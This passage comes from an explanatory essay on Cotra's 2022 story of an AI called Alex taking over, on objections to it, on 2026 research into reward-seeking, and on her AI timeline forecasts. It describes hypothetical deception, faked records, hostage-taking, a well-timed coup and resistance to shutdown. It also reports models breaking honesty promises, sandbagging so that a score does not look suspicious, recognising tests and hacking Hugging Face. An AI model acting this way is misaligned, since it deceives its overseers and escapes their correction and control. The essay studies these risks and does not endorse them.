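Students and employees also flatter the people who judge them. In Cotra's story, this kind of deception becomes dangerous only after Magma releases Alex. Hundreds of thousands or millions of copies, each working much faster than a person, start doing research. They design better chips and training methods, which let Magma run more and cleverer copies. Before long, Magma's staff are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex according to crude signs such as whether profits are rising.

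Cotra argued that at some point seizing control would earn Alex more reward than continuing to please people. This holds for several possible meanings of "wanting reward". If Alex cares about the number stored in Magma's data centre, it could capture the data centre and change the number. If it cares about people entering high scores, it could take those people hostage. If it cares about people believing that it does good work, it could fake the records they use to observe that work. In each case Alex would be applying what it learned in training to a new setting, so Cotra didn't expect better generalisation to remove the risk.

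This step also assumes, though Cotra did not say so explicitly, that Alex came to care about reward over a longer period than its training measured. Magma's training adds up reward only until the end of the current episode, which is one bounded stretch of work. A model that cared about nothing beyond that point would have no reason to want permanent control of its reward, and would gain from a takeover only if it could complete it before the episode ended.

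Alex might instead want something else. Cotra compared this with human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who want companionship, money and prestige. She argued that whatever Alex's copies wanted, they would probably get more of it if humans couldn't retrain them or switch them off. This step relies on instrumental convergence, so Garfinkel's and Thorstad's doubts about Carlsmith's report apply here too.

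Alex could also attempt a takeover too early and fail. The obvious response would be to give Alex a large penalty, then look for similar behaviour to penalise. Cotra expected this to teach Alex to avoid anything that people could catch and punish later. Alex would still have reason to attempt a coup that would succeed quickly, because nobody could penalise it afterwards. Magma could shut Alex down for good, but a competitor might then release a similar system.

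### Objections to the story

Some researchers told Cotra that honesty or obedience might be an especially simple strategy, which training would find first and keep even if deception scored slightly higher. She thought it dangerous to rely on a training method being powerful enough to produce a transformative model but too weak to find a strategy that reliably gets more reward. Karnofsky added that honesty may not be the simpler rule, because people want a model to follow something like "do what we would want if we understood everything you do", which could easily be harder to learn than "do what we reward".

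These replies show that developers shouldn't rely on luck, but they don't show that deception would displace honesty. A model's habits at the start of reinforcement learning affect which behaviours it tries, and training can only strengthen behaviours the model tries. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this with a simple mathematical model. One of the main effects is that behaviours that are more likely at the start tend to be strengthened more. If earlier training leaves a model mostly honest, reinforcement learning might entrench that honesty, especially where deception brings only a small advantage. The same effect could also entrench a bad habit.

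Alexander Turner, a co-author of one of the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad criticised, raised a different objection in July 2022. He argued that a model trained by reward need not want reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a robot earns reward for putting away rubbish, it was probably processing information about rubbish at the time, so training strengthens that processing rather than an interest in the reward signal. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagreed, holding that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward.

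Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. He had assumed that a system would have no knowledge of reward early in training. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably chooses reward over completing its task. Cotra had allowed for his original objection by arguing that Alex would seek control whatever it wanted. If Turner is right, her conclusion depends entirely on this second, more speculative argument.

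A third hope is that Alex might really want to help people. Cotra agreed that this was possible, and that a drive to help would earn reward early on, before Alex understood its situation. But later, Alex would get less reward for acting on it openly whenever its evaluators were mistaken. To keep the goal through training, Alex would have to deceive people just as a model with any other goal would. Training then couldn't favor the helpful model over the others, and many other early drives, such as curiosity or a preference for finishing quickly, would have earned reward too. This is a good reason not to assume that Alex is benevolent, but it doesn't establish how likely benevolence is, which depends on how training turns early drives into lasting goals.

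Cotra also considered whether Alex might have scruples. Some people had told her that few models would be willing to harm people on a large scale, because few humans are psychopaths. She replied that Alex's copies would live under the almost total control of a group that didn't share their values, and that ordinary people in that position might well rebel. Her answer assumes that human control frustrates Alex's interests. A model that didn't mind correction would have no reason to rebel, and developers can try to train models directly to accept correction.

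### How Karnofsky relaxed the assumptions

Cotra left it to Karnofsky to ask what would happen if people took more care. His companion piece kept her simplifications, including the race between companies and the absence of specific countermeasures. Readers of a later post suggested that developers could limit what a system can do, for instance by having it write plans that people check and carry out. Karnofsky agreed that this could help, but he expected a constant temptation to skip the checks as systems became more reliable, since giving a capable AI a goal and leaving it alone would be faster and would usually seem to work.

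Karnofsky was more hopeful in *Success without dignity*, which tells a story of avoiding catastrophe. The leading models of the time had learned mostly by predicting text, with a tiny amount of reinforcement learning. He thought this was favourable because such models would pick up many human concepts, and with so little reinforcement learning, developers had a good chance of scoring it accurately and leaving few openings for deception. He guessed that the situation would get worse.

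It has moved in the direction he feared. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as a standard stage of training that uses a rapidly growing amount of computation. Much of the reward now comes from automatic graders, such as programs that run tests on a model's code. Cotra's definition of HFDT allowed for these, although she expected human judgment to be especially important.

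### Evidence from 2026

The circling boat in Carlsmith's report exploited a badly chosen reward without any concept of reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-hacking and distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. A reward-seeker can behave perfectly, for example by declining to cheat on a coding task because it expects the grader to notice. Cotra's training game is a form of reward-seeking, so it is hard to detect from behaviour alone.

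Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The documents taught one copy that its grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and taught the other copy the reverse. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking. The documents covered users' preferences too because a model that learned only about the grader's might assume that users share them. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party on short programming tasks.

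They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% if they had taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the larger change was the fall to 9%. The late version could keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it had been taught the grader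 rewards.

This is direct evidence for the middle of Cotra's argument, where training pushes a model to put its judges' approval above its developers' wishes. It also counts against a strong version of Turner's objection, though the measure doesn't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The results cover a narrow set of mostly coding tasks, and developers normally add safety training before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

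Theoretical work suggests why reward-seeking might spread. Soubki and colleagues derived a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, with reward in place of reproductive success. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common in proportion to how closely it goes together with reward. If answers that involve reasoning about the grader tend to score above average, that reasoning becomes more common even though nobody meant to reward it. In the language models that Soubki and colleagues tested, the equation's estimates closely matched the actual changes in traits.

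Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread. The researchers checked it against real training runs on several models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when reward-seeking dominates, and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes this more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the tasks are diverse enough. HFDT depends on diverse tasks. Cotra had listed more varied training among the ordinary safety measures that wouldn't be enough, and if the hypothesis is right, it could make the problem worse.

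Models now recognise some tests, which bears on Cotra's claims about situational awareness and adversarial training. Højmark and colleagues used invented documents partly because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test. In transcripts they selected as examples, one model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the choice as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including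 ones where the model never mentioned grading, so reading a model's written reasoning won't catch every case.

None of these studies found a model with the goal of taking over. The nearest thing to evidence for Cotra's last step is Meinke's account of models that hacked into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, while pursuing a high score. He reads this as reward-seeking carried into a new situation, because training had surely never rewarded that act. It is still very different from an attempt to remove humans from control.

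Cotra expected the evidence to stay ambiguous even if models stopped failing safety tests, because one side would conclude that training works and the other that the models had learned to recognise tests. Developers can't safely give a model a real chance to overpower humanity, and a capable model might see through a fake one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested to her that a model could tell a real chance from a fake one by waiting until someone factored an extremely large number, which would cost too much to do just for a test but would probably happen eventually.

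## Cotra's shortened timelines, August 2022, and how they have held up

A few weeks after her essay on takeover, Cotra published new timelines. She said they resulted from gradual changes in her thinking over two years, and she expected to revise them again.

| Chance of TAI | Date in the 2020 forecast | Date in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
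| 60% | About 2064 | About 2050 |

Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. One way to measure a change like this is to compare the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18

0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54

Cotra's odds of TAI by 2036 roughly tripled, which means she thought that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her odds for 2050 rose by only half, so she had changed her mind mostly about the near future.

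### Why Cotra expected TAI sooner

Cotra shortened her timelines mainly because she lowered the bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough, because systems that sped up AI research would soon lead to systems that could do the other sciences. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, systems that made their field advance ten times faster would cut that to about one year.

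Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, and might also take a shorter effective horizon, with more frequent feedback in training. Cotra's case for a long horizon had rested on the need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and she hadn't seen much evidence that this ability now took less computation to train. Language models could pick up a pattern from a few examples, but people could pick up the same kind of pattern almost at once. The EfficientZero system had seemed to match human speed by learning video games from a couple of hours of play each, but Cotra thought a person would need only 15 to 60 seconds to grasp what it had learned in that time, such as which way the paddle moves.

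She now doubted that the first transformative systems would need this ability. A model that improves AI could rely mostly on skills it had already practised. It would have a huge amount of code to learn from, and code contains much of the reasoning behind it, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the underlying thinking and experimentation. The model could also try many small changes to training methods and keep those that worked. Cotra expected efficient learners to come later, after clumsier coding models had greatly accelerated the research.

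She therefore gave significant weight to an anchor that required less training computation, "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor centred on feedback every 32 seconds, while a language model gets feedback about every second. Because training computation is proportional to the horizon, this change alone would cut the requirement from 10³¹ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹. Cotra still expected developers to add reinforcement learning, but with far less data than the original training run.

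Her other reasons concerned growth and recent progress. The 2020 model had extended past trends in hardware and algorithms without accounting for how much would be invested in them. If AI products made money, companies would spend more on research, and early systems would do some of that research. Cotra had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had relied on an ageing chip, ignored the discounts that large companies get and assumed that developers used their chips less fully than they could. Together, these errors made her estimate too low by a factof nearly ten (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5). At the model's rate, prices would take about eight years to fall that much, though the correction applies only once.

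Deep learning also hadn't stalled in the previous two years. This shortened Cotra's timelines only modestly, because she had already given an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work. Progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, but she was unsure how much weight to give that.

### What Cotra still doubted

DeepMind's Chinchilla research, published in 2022, lengthened Cotra's timelines slightly. She had assumed that the data a model needs grows with its number of parameters raised to the power 0.8. The Chinchilla researchers found that data should grow in direct proportion to parameters to make the best use of a given amount of computation. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters would then need 1,000 times as much data, instead of the roughly 250 times given by Cotra's formula.

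Some readers thought she had this backwards. They argued that developers could keep using the old recipe, so discovering a better one can only bring TAI closer. That is right if TAI requires a certain level of performance. But Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. The brain may be a poor guide to size, though. As one reader pointed out, an animal can't easily double its lifespan to gather more experience, so evolution may have built a larger network than an engineer with plenty of data would need.

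Cotra was also surprised that companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models. She had expected assistants that wrote emails or did simple shopping, and coding tools that people liked more than Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time. This might mean the models were less impressive than they seemed, or harder to turn into products. She considered both of these reasons for later dates much weaker than her reasons for earlier ones.

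She also rejected several claims common among people with very short timelines. She didn't expect AI to leap forward because someone stumbled on a "deep core of intelligence". When a commenter suggested that the ability to automate AI research was such a core, she replied that coding models already did a little of this and would gradually do more, perhaps quite fast. She gave only about a 15% chance that training TAI would cost less than $10 billion, and similar odds that it would be trained by a company with less than 2% of the value of the biggest technology companies. She also doubted that there was a sharp "point of no return" well before TAI, since people could still shut down data centres at a late stage.

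Cotra wrote about the pressures on her judgement. A big revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which gave her a motive to move too slowly. But most of her friends had short timelines, which made their decision to work on AI risk look better. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said they were too early. The new dates had little effect on grants, because Open Philanthropy was already short of people to find and assess AI risk projects, not money.

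### Objections to the new dates

Several commenters noticed that the probabilities rose unevenly. Cotra gave TAI a 10% chance by 2026, only 5% more by 2030, then another 20% by 2036. One reader suggested that growth in training computation might be about to reach its limit, which would make some sense of the slower rise in the late 2020s. Cotra conceded that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, though she warned that such intuitions change from day to day.

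Another commenter objected that the yearly chance of TAI fell too steeply after 2040, from an average of 3.75 percentage points between 2036 and 2040 to one point during the 2040s. Under this forecast, if TAI hadn't arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade. Cotra replied that spending on training was rising quickly because it had started low. Once developers were paying tens of billions of dollars, they couldn't keep multiplying their budgets, and progress would slow. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that nobody knows when the slowdown will come, and that spreading it over several possible dates would give a smoother curve. The correction is sound, but it affects the shape of the curve more than the forecast's main conclusion.

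One commenter raised a more serious challenge to the lower bar itself. Cotra's argument assumes that AI research is short of labour, but the commenter thought it was mainly short of computation. Recent records on tests of mathematics and general knowledge had come from fairly simple techniques and massive computing power, so on this view replacing the researchers wouldn't get more out of the available computers.

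In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from it that extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computation. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which he had seen economists endorse. A shortage could still appear later, and some better algorithms may emerge only in larger training runs.

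Another commenter asked about regulation and suggested that a coordinated slowdown could delay TAI by decades, since chip factories are expensive and easy for governments to control. A different reader expected politics to prevent effective rules until it was too late. Cotra's 2020 report didn't try to model events that halt normal progress, so the forecast describes what happens if nobody deliberately stops that progress.

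### How the inputs compared with the data

By 2025, researchers could check the model's growth rates against five years of data. Alexander recounts the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on John Crox's report card for a 2023 model by Davidson. Davidson had extended Cotra's framework to include AI's contribution to its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox used estimates from Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, as the actual figures.

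Crox's comparison centred on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres, but they left out the lengthening of training runs. Their main mistake was on algorithmic progress, which they expected to multiply effective compute by about 1.3 a year. The actual figure was about 3.0, and this difference accounts for most of the threefold shortfall.

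Small differences in annual growth become large differences in dates. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At constant rates, the time needed to cover it is:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, the date moves from 2042 to 2032. This is a rough guide, because growth rates change and Cotra's model put limits on them. Crox reran Davidson's full model with Epoch's figures and got AGI in 2030.

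The error came partly from Cotra's main source, Hernandez and Brown's paper on how quickly the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen. She had assumed a slower rate for TAI. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task, and researchers had already found many of the available compute savings, while many more remained to be found on the hardest tasks.

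Cotra therefore adjusted Hernandez and Brown's rate in the wrong direction, but even their unadjusted rate, which works out at about 1.7-fold a year, would have closed less than a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0.

Cotra's 2022 update largely kept her assumption about the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, also writing in 2022, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He added, as Barnett had, that using single values for growth rates made the model overconfident. Alexander thinks ranges might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. The 2020 model gave less than a 10% chance of TAI by the date that is now a typical median forecast.

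Using forecasts from better-known forecasters wouldn't have corrected the mistake. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* replaces several inputs in Cotra's model with forecasts that superforecasters made in a tournament on existential risk. This moves the model's median to about 2090, even further from what the growth data suggest.

The data provide less evidence about which anchor was right. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor must be wrong because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but he is comparing two different quantities. METR's "time horizon" measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon measures how often a model gets feedback in training. A model trained on frequent feedback might still complete long tasks. Alexander's claim that moderate errors about the horizon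 matter less than errors about growth is better supported. At growth of 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the training requirement shifts the date by only about a year.

### The argument over Open Philanthropy's record

As AGI forecasts moved earlier, critics including Yudkowsky turned to Open Philanthropy's forecasting record. One participant in this later debate distinguished two complaints: that Cotra's model was a mistake from the start, and that it was a useful contribution but Open Philanthropy was wrong to act on it. The participant favoured judging such work by whether it moved the discussion forward, and recalled Kokotajlo arguing for ten-year timelines in a 2022 talk and saying that he stood on Cotra's shoulders. Another participant denied that Kokotajlo's models built on hers.

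Some critics accused Cotra of picking a socially acceptable date and building the model to fit it. One of them cited her 2022 update, which shortened her timelines in about five ways rather than simply by raising her estimate of algorithmic progress. The update does show that the model left plenty of room for judgement, but the critic admitted that it doesn't prove a social motive. Cotra had also told readers in 2020 that algorithmic progress was her least researched input, which would be odd if she had built the model to reach a chosen answer.

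The complaint about how Open Philanthropy used the forecast is harder to dismiss. Cotra had said that the decision depended mostly on the chance of TAI within 10 to 20 years, and underestimating growth lowers that chance. Still, her 15% by 2036 was above the 10% that Karnofsky had given in 2016 as a reason to make AI a priority. The error in the median probably did less practical harm than its size suggests, and the harm would have been mostly to decisions about urgency.

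### Cotra's timelines since 2022

Cotra has since forecast several milestones other than TAI. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from late 2023, her median was 13 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's was four years, and Epoch researcher Ege Erdil's was 40. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every kind of remote work in the early 2030s. She thought such systems might need only another year or two to control enough machinery to help build more of themselves.

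In January 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She also predicted that the best model in December would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, up from about five hours when she wrote. Within weeks METR, which Cotra had joined by then, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the newest models. In March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already looked much too conservative.

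METR's November investigation bears more directly on Cotra's 2022 argument. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met if progress is twice as fast as before and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI. The company said in a stock-market filing that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that it probably already had. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so Anthropic could still be some way short of the threshold.

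Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year. This extrapolation depends on the feedback loop she described in 2022, which Davidson thinks could still weaken.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect that in 2027 there will be an AI good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.
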